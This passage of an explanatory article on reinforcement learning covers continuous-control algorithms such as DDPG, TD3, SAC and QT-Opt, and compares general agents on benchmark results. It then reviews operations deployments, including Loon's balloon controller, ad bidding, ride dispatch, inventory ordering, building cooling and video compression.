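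| Run (cheetah) | 0.90 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| Walk on two legs | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Hop on one leg | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grasp an object at a random position | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Hit a puck to a target | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Median of 26 tasks | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The recipe therefore worked for continuous control too, and target networks mattered as much as they had on Atari. Learning from pixels also worked, but it gave a higher average score than learning from joint states on only five of the 26 tasks.

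Lillicrap and colleagues wrote that their algorithm, DDPG, "robustly solves" more than 20 tasks, which is generous given how much its results varied between runs. Its best run beat the planner on ten of the physics tasks, but its average score did so on only two. On the puck task, the best run scored 1.74, nearly six times the average. In the racing game, some runs completed a lap and others failed to learn a sensible policy.

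The rewards were also far more helpful than an Atari score. Researchers designed them to give the agent feedback at every step, such as a reward for forward speed or for being close to a target, and a penalty for falling. The agent therefore didn't have to find something like a distant key by chance before it got any feedback.

In 2026 DDPG won a Test of Time award from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR (2026) called it the first algorithm to avoid both hand-designed input features and grids of motor settings that grew too large.

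### TD3: two critics and the lower estimate

DDPG was hard to use because small changes in its settings could ruin learning. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) traced part of the trouble to overestimation, which double DQN had reduced on Atari. DDPG takes no explicit maximum, but its actor moves towards actions that the critic rates highly, including those it overrates. The inflated values then enter the critic's training targets, so the critic learns them and the actor moves further towards the overrated actions.

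Double DQN's remedy hardly helped. It takes its second opinion from the target network, and in DDPG the networks change so slowly that the two opinions are nearly the same. The new algorithm, TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), trains two separate critics and uses the lower estimate:

y = r + γ min( Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′) ), where a′ = μ′(s′) + a little noise

With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and estimates of 10.0 and 9.4 for the next state, the target uses the lower estimate and is 1 + 0.99 × 9.4 = 10.31 instead of 10.90. Both critics train towards this target. The lower estimate may be too low, but the actor avoids actions that the critics underrate, so such an error is less likely to spread than an overestimate.

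TD3 makes two further changes. It adds small, bounded noise to the target action a′, so that the target reflects the value of a small neighbourhood of actions. This stops the actor from exploiting a narrow spike in the critic's estimates. TD3 also updates the actor and the target networks only once for every two critic updates.

An experiment on a simulated hopping robot motivated the delay. When Fujimoto and colleagues kept the actor fixed, the critic's estimates settled even without a target network. When the actor learned as well, the estimates diverged unless the target network changed slowly. A bad critic and a bad actor make each other worse, so the critic needs time to improve before the actor changes.

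Fujimoto and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times for a million steps. The table gives the highest average return during training for a public version of DDPG, their own version with better settings, and TD3.

| Simulated robot | Public DDPG | Retuned DDPG | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 3,306 | 8,577 | 9,637 |
| One-legged hopper | 2,020 | 1,860 | 3,564 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,844 | 3,098 | 4,683 |
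| Four-legged "ant" | 1,005 | 889 | 4,372 |

Better settings account for most of the gain on the cheetah but gave none on the ant. Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates was decisive on the ant, where TD3's final score fell from 4,185 to 850 without it. Removing the minimum made no real difference on the cheetah.

### SAC: a reward for staying unpredictable

Soft actor-critic, or SAC, addresses the same brittleness by changing what the agent maximises. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, added a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the actor's choices are. SAC's actor outputs a range of likely actions with their probabilities, and the agent maximises

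the sum of ( reward + α × entropy of the policy )

The temperature α sets how much randomness is worth. The agent gives up actions that are clearly bad but keeps trying several that look equally good. It explores without separate noise, and its policy is less likely to collapse early onto a single mediocre habit. The target, with TD3's pair of critics, is

y = r + γ ( min( Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′) ) − α log π(a′ | s′) )

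Here the program draws a′ at random from the current policy, and π(a′ | s′) is the probability density of that action. If α is 0.2 and the density is 0.5, the last term adds 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.14 to the value of the next state. The term is larger for less likely actions.

In tests with five runs per task, SAC roughly matched the other methods on easier robots and did much better on harder ones. These included a humanoid with 21 motor commands, on which DDPG made no progress. Haarnoja and colleagues also trained a version of SAC on the humanoid without the random policy or the entropy bonus. Its five runs differed widely, while SAC's were much alike.

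The first version of SAC was still sensitive to the scale of the rewards, and the right scale differed from task to task. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten. When the rewards were too small, the agent acted almost at random, and when they were too large, it stopped exploring. In a second paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) adjusted α automatically, raising it when the policy's average entropy falls below a chosen level and lowering it when the entropy is above that level.

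The TD3 and SAC teams disagreed about which algorithm was better. Fujimoto and colleagues measured SAC at 2,347 on the cheetah and 655 on the ant, far below TD3, while Haarnoja and colleagues found SAC ahead on the hardest tasks. Each team ran the other's public code. The first version of SAC needed a tuned reward scale, which may explain part of the gap. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on TD3, concludes that no method in this family has consistently outperformed the others.

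SAC also learned on real machines. A small four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours, or 160,000 control steps, with no simulation beforehand. After training only on flat ground, it also managed a slope, wooden blocks and a few steps. As in *Physical Atari*, a single observation was not enough because of the delay between command and movement, so the input included the last five observations and actions. The setup still needed a motion-capture system to measure speed, penalties designed for the ways this robot usually fell, and a person to reset it.

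A robot hand with three fingers took 20 hours to learn to turn a valve to a given position from camera images, but three hours when it was given the valve's angle.

### Q-learning without an actor

DDPG, TD3 and SAC all add an actor. Two other methods kept Q-learning's original form and found the best action in other ways.

Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, applied Q-learning to robot arms that pick objects out of a bin. They rejected an actor as too unstable for a project in which every experiment was expensive. Instead, QT-Opt's network takes a camera image and a proposed movement, and the program searches for the movement with the highest Q-value. It scores 64 random movements, keeps the best six, draws 64 more from a bell curve fitted to those six, and picks the best of the new ones. Unlike an actor that follows a slope, this search can handle Q-values with several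 separate peaks, for example one above each object.

QT-Opt requires a lot of computation. Each target takes 128 evaluations of a network with 1.2 million weights, and the system used 1,000 parallel jobs to compute targets.

Seven robot arms made 580,000 grasp attempts over four months, about 800 robot hours in all. Random movements would almost never have lifted anything, so a simple hand-written program with a success rate of 15–30% collected the early data. The learned policy took over once it succeeded half the time. The reward was 1 for lifting an object, with a penalty of 0.05 per step to encourage speed.

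The policy trained on these stored attempts succeeded 87% of the time on objects absent from training. After 28,000 further attempts with the latest policy, it succeeded 96% of the time, against 78% for an earlier method trained on 900,000 attempts. The earlier method considered only the next grasp, whereas QT-Opt learned to prepare for a grasp, for instance by knocking over a ketchup bottle that was easier to lift lying down, and to try again when an object slipped.

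The network received information about the gripper as well as pixels. In a shorter training run, the image alone gave a success rate of 53%. Adding whether the gripper was open raised it to 58%, and adding the gripper's height as well raised it to 70%, although the network could in principle have worked out both from the image.

Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, returned to the grid that Lillicrap and colleagues had ruled out. Their agent, DecQN, gives each motor its own small set of outputs and treats the value of a whole action as the average of the parts:

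Q(s, a) = ( Q₁(s, a₁) + Q₂(s, a₂) + … + Q_M(s, a_M) ) / M

Suppose one motor's values for reverse, off and forward are 4, 6 and 5, and another's are 8, 7 and 3. The best joint action is "off" for the first motor and "reverse" for the second, with an average value of (6 + 8) / 2 = 7. The program finds it by picking the highest of three values for each motor, without listing the nine combinations. For a simulated dog with 38 motor commands, DecQN needs 114 outputs, while a separate output for every combination would require 3³⁸ outputs, or more than 10¹⁸.

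DecQN adds double Q-learning, prioritised replay and multi-step returns from Rainbow. With one set of hyperparameters, ten runs per task and only three settings per motor, it matched two leading actor-critic methods on tasks as complex as controlling a simulated dog. An ordinary DQN with the same three motor settings did equally well on the simplest robots but ran out of memory on the complex ones. When learning from pixels, DecQN was competitive on most tasks but weaker on the humanoid.

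DecQN averages a separate value for each motor, so it cannot express that two motors must act together. If both should push forward or both should pull back, and mixed choices are penalized, neither motor has a best setting independent of the other. DecQN could not reliably solve a one-step game of this kind when the penalty was high. It did solve a version in which the actions changed a point's velocity over many steps, because each motor's values depend on the whole state, and the velocity showed which way the point was already moving. The state of a walking robot provides similar information.

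Always using full force can work in simulation but may not suit real machines. *Growing Q-Networks* (2024) notes that it can waste energy and wear out hardware, while a finer grid of force levels makes the motors harder to coordinate.

### The random-search objection

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), Mania, Guy and Recht questioned whether the standard tasks needed deep learning. They used linear policies, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the joint readings. Their program made small random changes to the weights, tested each change in both directions, and moved the weights towards the changes that scored higher. On the MuJoCo running and walking tasks, this matched deep reinforcement learning methods in score and in the amount of experience needed.

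The cheetah in DDPG's experiments has 17 readings and six motors, so a linear policy for it needs 17 × 6 = 102 weights, while a DDPG network has about 130,000. A high score on these robots is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can learn anything complicated.

The objection applies only to tasks where the input is a short list of joint readings and the agent gets a well-designed reward at every step. A weighted sum of pixels cannot recognise the same object in different positions, and a linear layer on raw pixels had already done badly on Atari.

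Harder simulated robots also reveal differences between methods that score similarly on the older ones. Liu and colleagues compared MR.Q, a recent general agent, with an extended TD3 that learns to predict the next observation. The extended TD3 scored slightly higher on the older ant (8,156 against 7,514) and walker (6,009 against 5,431). On the running task for the 38-command dog, it scored 66 points out of a possible 1,000 and MR.Q scored 300, so neither had really learned to run. They did not test linear policies, so their result shows the weakness of the older benchmark but not how far random search can go.

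### One agent for games and robots

By the early 2020s, Q-learning had split into algorithms specialised for different kinds of task. Rainbow's settings suit Atari and TD3's suit simulated robots, and Acharjee and Ravindran note that neither algorithm does well on the other's tasks. Researchers have recently looked for one algorithm that handles both with the same settings.

The best-known attempt is DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. It learns a model that compresses each observation and predicts the next compressed state and the reward. An actor and a critic then train on short sequences that the model generates. To handle numbers of very different scales, DreamerV3 predicts the natural logarithm of one plus each number's size. A reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9, so neither dominates training.

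MR.Q also learns to make predictions, but does not use them as practice experience. It combines TD3's two critics and noisy target actions with multi-step returns and prioritised replay from DQN's successors. Only the part that reads the observation changes between tasks, with convolutional layers for images and fully connected layers for joint readings. MR.Q uses an actor even for games. It represents a joystick action as a list with a 1 for the chosen action and zeros elsewhere, so the actor can output it like a set of motor commands.

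Liu and colleagues compared these agents with their own NASDAQ, with TD7 (a descendant of TD3) and with TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model. The table shows interquartile means. The Gym scores cover five MuJoCo robots, and a score of 1 matches a version of TD3. The DeepMind Control scores cover 28 tasks, with a maximum of 1,000 points. The last column shows the human-normalised score on Atari 100k.

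| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control, joint states | DeepMind Control, pixels | Atari 100k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.68 | 577 | 452 | 54% |
| MR.Q | 1.36 | 886 | 686 | 41% |
| NASDAQ | 1.50 | 898 | 701 | 42% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.20 | 868 | 501 | not tested |
| TD7 | 1.14 | 726 | not tested | not tested |

DreamerV3 is the best of the general agents on Atari but well behind on robots, and the reverse is true of MR.Q. DreamerV3 also uses a network of about 200 million weights on Atari, 40 times the size of NASDAQ's. An agent's results can differ widely even between similar tasks. TD-MPC2 nearly matches MR.Q on DeepMind Control from joint states but reaches only a fifth of TD3's level on Gym, although both sets of tasks run on the same simulator.

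NASDAQ's results suggest that some of these failures come from differences in the range of the readings. An agent that learns by predicting the next observation concentrates on the readings with the largest range, because they produce the largest errors. In the extended TD3, the prediction error was at most 0.16 on four Gym robots, but 139 on the humanoid and 272 on the dog. Liu and colleagues rescaled each reading by its recent mean and standard deviation, leaving out episodes with unusually low scores. Without any prediction task, this raised NASDAQ's score on DeepMind Control from 645 to 834. DDPG had used batch normalisation ten years earlier to handle readings in different units.

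NASDAQ's developers, however, chose the weights of its prediction tasks separately for each group of tasks, and switched one prediction task off when the input was joint readings because it slightly hurt performance. Acharjee and Ravindran's ULD uses the same settings on 80 tasks. In their summary, it reaches 97% of TD7's level on Gym and 94% of DreamerV3's on Atari, but the interquartile means of the individual Atari scores show a much wider gap. They did not compare ULD with MR.Q.

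In Liu and colleagues' tests, a general agent loses little to specialists on simulated robots. On Gym, MR.Q comes close to the best specialist, the extended TD3, which scores 1.44. It also beats DrQ-v2, a specialist in control from pixels, by 686 to 545. On Atari, the general agent falls far behind, as BBF's lead on Atari 100k shows. On the same 28 DeepMind Control tasks, replacing joint readings with pixels lowers DreamerV3's and MR.Q's scores by about a fifth and TD-MPC2's by more than two-fifths.

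## Does it work for operations tasks?

Operations tasks are the repeated decisions that keep a business or a machine running, such as how much stock to order, which driver to send to a passenger and how cold to keep the water in a cooling plant. Like Atari games, they have states, actions and delayed rewards, but they lack several things that DQN's training relied on.

Exploration is riskier in operations than on Atari. A DQN agent plays at random for its first 56 minutes and loses only points. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that engineers at Meta keep half-trained bidding programs out of live advertising auctions because even a slightly poor one can lose millions of dollars within hours. Many tasks also have limits that must hold at all times, such as the temperature in a clinic. Results arrive late and are hard to separate from the effects of other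 causes. A shop finds out whether it ordered the right amount only after the goods arrive, and by then a holiday may have changed demand. The learner usually has to beat a rule that specialists have tuned for years, which is much harder than beating random play. Simulators of buildings and markets are only approximations, whereas an Atari emulator runs the game itself.

Researchers applied Q-learning to operations tasks before DQN existed. Crites and Barto (1996) used it to train neural networks to run four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. After 60,000 hours of simulated operation, the networks beat the best dispatching rules the two researchers knew of.

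### Steering a balloon with three actions

Loon, a sister company of Google, flew balloons about 20 km up to provide internet access to the area below. A balloon had to stay within 50 km of a ground station, but it had no engine to push it sideways. It steered by changing altitude, because winds at different heights blow in different directions (Greaves and Castro, 2022, *The Balloon Learning Environment*).

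Every three minutes, the agent chooses to go up, go down or stay. According to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, an open simulator of the task, the balloon rises by releasing air, which takes almost no energy, and sinks by pumping air in, which drains the battery at night. Two days of flight involve 960 decisions, so there are 3⁹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁵⁸, possible sequences of actions.

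The state is a list of 1,099 numbers. Most describe the wind at many altitudes, and the rest describe the balloon itself, including its battery. The balloon can measure the wind only where it is, so a statistical model combines those measurements with the weather forecast and estimates how uncertain each value is. The reward is highest within 50 km of the station and falls off exponentially beyond that, so an agent that has drifted away still earns more reward by moving closer. An adjustment to the reward discourages wasting power.

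The learner uses QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns for each action. Its network has seven hidden layers of 600 units, with 51 outputs for each action (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). That makes about 2.9 million weights. The network needs no convolutional layers because its input is a list of measurements instead of a picture.

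Training ran for more than a month on many machines in Loon's own simulator. Candido (2020) reports in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the agent trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. At 20 decisions an hour, ten million hours is 200 million decisions, four times as many as DQN made on each game. The researchers also added random noise to the wind data so that the agent would encounter a range of conditions, as Axios reported in *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020).

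Loon first flew the learned controller over Peru in July 2019, next to a balloon that used StationSeeker, the rule-based controller its engineers had refined for years. The learned controller stayed closer to the target throughout. One pair of balloons is weak evidence, so Loon then ran a 39-day test over the Pacific, with nearly 3,000 flight hours under the learned controller. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) reported in *Nature* that it kept balloons in range 79% of the time, against 72% for StationSeeker, and used less power. StationSeeker headed straight for the centre of the area and often flew past it. The learned controller let balloons drift near the edge, which saved energy for when it had to manoeuvre.

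Loon then put the controller into normal service, inside a safety layer that could override it. The company closed in 2021, so nobody knows how the controller would have performed over several years.

Weather and sounding balloons, which carry fewer resources for changing altitude than Loon's did, have been harder to control. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites simulations in which a SAC agent kept a weather balloon in range for 25% of the flight and a DQN agent kept a sounding balloon in range for 12.5%. The Balloon Learning Environment includes a plain DQN agent mainly to show that the task is not simple, according to its *Getting Started* guide.

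### A planner with the same information

The flight tests compared reinforcement learning only with hand-written rules. The natural alternative is model-predictive control (MPC), in which a program uses a model of the system to plan a series of actions, carries out the first few and then plans again. Researchers had often dismissed it for balloons because wind forecasts are unreliable.

Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, tested that assumption. Their planner starts with about 100 rough plans for the next 12 hours and predicts where each would take the balloon. It picks the best one and improves it by gradient descent on a penalty that rises with distance from the station and when the battery is low. It flies the first 72 minutes of the improved plan, then replans. They compared it with Loon's learned controller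 on 10,000 simulated two-day flights.

| Measure | Planner | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Power-safety violations per flight | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Computing time per decision | 0.131 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| Training needed | None | More than a month |

The planner kept the balloon in range for 1.8 more hours a day, although both controllers had the same wind estimates. It also scored higher on the reward that the learned controller was trained to maximise. Both figures are far below those from the Pacific, at least partly because the simulator places balloons at random points near the equator, some of which have no useful winds.

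The planner had an advantage because it used the simulator's own equations for the balloon, but it still outperformed the learned controller when Pasetsky and colleagues gave it a much cruder model. The learned controller matched it only when they made the forecast errors about three times as large as usual. The planner treats its wind estimates as exact, while the learned controller was trained on noisy winds and limits extreme wind values before they reach its network.

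Candido had argued that reinforcement learning does most of the computation during training and leaves little for the flight. That matters for a large fleet, but 0.13 seconds of computation is negligible for a balloon that needs a new decision every three minutes. Nobody has reported flying the planner on a real balloon. Even so, the comparison shows that beating StationSeeker is no evidence that the learned controller was the best available method.

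### Notifications, bids, prices and rides

Several internet companies have applied DQN or a similar method to decisions they make millions of times a day. Horizon, Facebook's reinforcement learning platform, used DQN to decide whether to send or drop a notification (Gauci et al., 2018). DQN replaced a supervised system that predicted how people would respond to each notification. A Q-value can also include later effects, such as a person no longer opening the app after getting too many messages. Because Q-learning is off-policy, the network could train on records of what the earlier system had sent.

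Rawat's survey gives figures for four other systems, all from live tests.

| Task | Learner | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search advertising at Alibaba | DQN | Bids set per keyword | 13.0% more sales per unit of cost |
| Clearance prices on Alibaba's shopping site Tmall | DQN | Prices set by staff | Revenue per visitor of 0.22 against 0.16 (rescaled) |
| Advertising bids at Meta | Actor-critic, trained on logs | The same bidding rule before tuning | 0.16–0.17% on Meta's main measure |
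| Ride dispatch at DiDi | Table of state values | DiDi's existing dispatcher | 1.3% more income for drivers |

In Alibaba's advertising system, the network picks one of 100 settings for a bidding formula once an hour, and the formula then sets the bid in every auction during that hour. The team trained the network on complete auction logs, which made it possible to work out what any other bid would have won, and replayed 200 billion auctions in about two hours.

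The first live test covered ten advertisers with no keywords in common, and sales per unit of cost rose by 35%. When a thousand competing advertisers used the same method, the gain fell to 6.3%, because each network's bids raised the prices the others paid. Adding the advertisers' combined sales to each network's reward raised the gain to 13%. This problem does not arise in single-player games, where nothing else in the environment learns.

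The pricing team had no simulator, so it first trained its DQN on past prices that specialists had set, to avoid losing money at the start. It could not randomise prices across customers because charging them different prices at the same time was illegal. Instead, it compared the products the DQN priced with similar products that staff priced. This is weaker evidence because the two groups may differ in ways that nobody measured.

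Meta's engineers kept their existing bidding rule and used reinforcement learning only to tune a couple of dozen numbers inside it. They collected the training data by adding small random variations to real bids, which lowered performance by about half a percent for two weeks. The tuning produced only a tiny gain, but each test covered about 50 billion ad impressions, enough to detect it reliably.

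### How a learned value changes a match

DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, shows how reinforcement learning can assist an older method without replacing it. Every two seconds, an optimiser pairs waiting passengers with free drivers so that the total score of all the pairs is as high as possible. A score based only on the fare would ignore where the trip leaves the driver. DiDi therefore learns a value V(s) for each location, the income a driver there can expect over the rest of the day, using the same bootstrapping idea as Q-learning. In simplified form, the score of a trip from s to s′ is

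score = fare + γ V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a driver is in a place worth 105, and γ is 0.99. A trip with a fare of 30 to a place worth 100 scores 30 + 99 − 105 = 24. A trip with a fare of 25 to a place worth 120 scores 25 + 118.8 − 105 = 38.8, so the lower-fare trip is better. The full score also accounts for cancellations and pickup distance.

An earlier version, which Qin and colleagues described in 2020, estimated the values with a neural network and raised driver income and completed trips by about 0.5–2% in tests in several cities. The later system went back to using a table, which it updates every ten seconds from current trips. In a two-week test in five cities, the change in driver income ranged from −0.7% to +2.0%, with the gains mainly in the larger cities.

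### Ordering stock

Inventory management is an old problem with strong classical solutions. The best known is the base-stock rule, under which a firm orders enough to bring its stock on hand plus stock on order up to a target level.

Oroojlooyjadid and Nazari (2017), in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, trained a DQN for a classroom exercise in which players at four stages of a supply chain order from one another, each seeing only their own stock and orders. In simulations, their agent ordered nearly optimally when its partners followed base-stock rules. It also did better than a base-stock rule when its partners ordered as people tend to, a case with no known optimal policy.

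Later work was less encouraging. Gijsbrechts and colleagues (2022) tested A3C, the actor-critic method with parallel players, on three standard inventory problems. According to Rawat's summary, deep reinforcement learning matched good heuristics on some of these problems, but only after extensive tuning, and specialised rules often performed better.

If demand does not depend on how much a shop orders, the shop can replay last year's sales to calculate what would have happened under any other ordering policy. It only has to estimate demand on days when the shelf was empty. Madeka and colleagues (2022) at Amazon used such a replay to train a policy network without Q-values. They calculated directly how a small change in each of the network's weights would alter the total cost of a simulated period. Their method is much less sensitive to its settings than DDPG.

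Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, made DDPG practical for Alibaba by building the base-stock rule into it. The network outputs a target level, not an order, and the order is

order = max( target − stock on hand and on the way, 0 )

If the target is 500, with 200 items in the warehouse and 120 on the way, the order is 180. An untrained network can no longer place a huge order for a product that is overstocked. The network also sets the target as a weighted combination of recent and forecast demand, so the same weights can serve a product that sells 10 a week and one that sells 10,000. Both changes make sensible policies easier to find, and the network can still represent every policy it could before.

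The base-stock rule helped most with tuning. In one comparison, DDPG needed 17 trials of different settings without the rule and 11 with it to overtake Amazon's method. For PPO, the number fell from 32 to 7. Alibaba also found that DDPG beat Amazon's method on 55,000 product histories of 90 days each, although the two performed equally well in synthetic tests with plenty of data.

By October 2025 a single DeepStock policy was ordering stock for every product that Alibaba sells on Tmall, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The gains were smaller at full scale than in a July 2024 pilot, for which Alibaba had picked the products by hand. In the pilot, products spent 9.5 fewer days in the warehouse on average, and the share of days that ended out of stock fell by 0.8 percentage points. When Alibaba extended the system to all products in April 2025, warehouse time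 fell by one day for international products and two for domestic ones, with no change in stockouts. The full-rollout figures compare the system with a simulation of the old policy, so they are less certain than results from a live test. Alibaba estimates that holding less stock saves about 13 million renminbi a year in capital costs.

### Cooling buildings without a simulator

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, had no simulator, and they could not replay past data because a building's temperature depends on what the controller did. They controlled the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the agent received 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run.

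The method, BCOOLER, keeps a learned action value but drops much of the rest of DQN. The network takes the state and a proposed action together, as QT-Opt's does, and predicts the energy the plant will use over a fixed period ahead. It is trained on the energy the plant actually used, so it needs neither bootstrapping nor a target network. The program scores 100,000 candidate actions. It discards any that are likely to break one of 24 limits on future measurements, allowing a margin for disagreement between several networks, and normally picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. If no action looks safe, the building's normal controller takes over.

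The main problem was a shortage of data. One day gives about 300 examples, as many as an Atari agent collects in 20 seconds. Records from before the experiment were of little use because the old controller followed fixed rules and rarely varied its settings. A network trained on them ignored the actions and predicted energy use from the weather and the load alone. Luo and colleagues preferred data from BCOOLER's own exploration. They also checked the network's predictions against what engineers knew, such as how energy use should change when the water is half a degree warmer.

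For three months at each site, BCOOLER and the building's usual controller ran the plant on alternate days. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and stayed within the comfort limits about as well. The usual controller was a strong baseline because engineers had tuned it before the test. But the tests ran in mild seasons, and BCOOLER saved the least energy when the weather was hot and the plant was near full capacity. Each site had only one system to test, so Luo and colleagues could not measure which parts of the method mattered.

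They chose reinforcement learning partly because MPC needs a detailed physical model of each building. Lazic and colleagues (2018) had already avoided this requirement at a Google data centre. They varied the fans and water valves within safe limits for a few hours, fitted a simple linear model to the results and used it for MPC. Their controller ran the cooling more efficiently than the existing one. The server floor is easier to control than a whole cooling plant, because its temperatures respond quickly and almost linearly.

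There is little evidence that either reinforcement learning or model predictive control (MPC) is better. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022) reports an 8% saving from reinforcement learning, similar to the savings reported for MPC but with far less computation during operation. The comparison is rough because the MPC results come from other studies.

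### Compressing video

Video compression is the operations task most like a game. For each frame, an encoder picks a number from 0 to 255 that sets how coarsely to compress it, and the whole video must stay within a bit budget. The encoder is software, so the agent can train on the real system as often as needed.

Mandhane and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero, DeepMind's planning agent, to compress video within a bit budget. It received a reward of +1 for beating the running average of its own past results on the same video and −1 otherwise, with staying within the budget counting before picture quality. In tests, the best version needed 6.3% fewer bits than the standard encoder for the same quality, and it exceeded the budget on 16% of videos, against 64% for the standard encoder. The live version saved about 4% of bits on the part of YouTube's traffic where it ran. It uses only the trained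 network because MuZero's search would be too slow.

### What the successful cases have in common

Most of the successful systems could easily get experience that closely matched the real task. Loon had its simulator, Alibaba could replay auctions and past demand, and the video agent practised on the encoder itself. Where developers lacked such a source, they relied heavily on people, using specialists' past prices at Tmall and engineering knowledge in the cooling plants.

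The learner also set only one quantity in each system, such as a number in a bidding formula, a term in DiDi's matching score or the target level in an ordering rule, and the existing system did the rest. This limits both the damage from a bad decision and the possible gain. Rawat finds that improvements over well-tuned live systems are typically one or two percent. A gain that small is measurable and worth having only for a company that makes the same decision an enormous number of times, and nearly all the confirmed deployments come from a few very large technology companies.

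Classical methods remain competitive when a good model is available and there is time to plan, as with the balloons. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, reaches a similar view for particle accelerators and detectors. Reinforcement learning suits repeated tasks with a fast simulator, decisions needed within microseconds, and equipment that may develop faults. Someone who needs one good setting rather than a rule for every situation is often better off with Bayesian optimisation, which finds good settings in few trials.

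Even with suitable data, it is hard to tell before launch whether a new policy is better than the old one. Rawat simulated a shop that had to rank six discount policies using only its sales records. When a network learned to estimate each policy's value from records of random discounts, its ranking had a correlation of −0.04 with the true one. The best policy was never to offer a discount, and the random records contained few of the situations that arise under that policy. Records from seven past policies raised the correlation to 0.70. A company that has always followed one rule therefore has the least reliable evidence about how other rules would perform.

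The only company in Rawat's survey that isn't a large technology company is a Chinese budget hotel chain, which tested reinforcement learning in five hotels in 2015. Its managers would not follow a room allocation they couldn't explain, so the agent chose only the average discount, from three levels, and stored its values in a table the managers could read. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8% compared with similar hotels, and the chain adopted the system. The system used no neural network, replay memory or bootstrapping.
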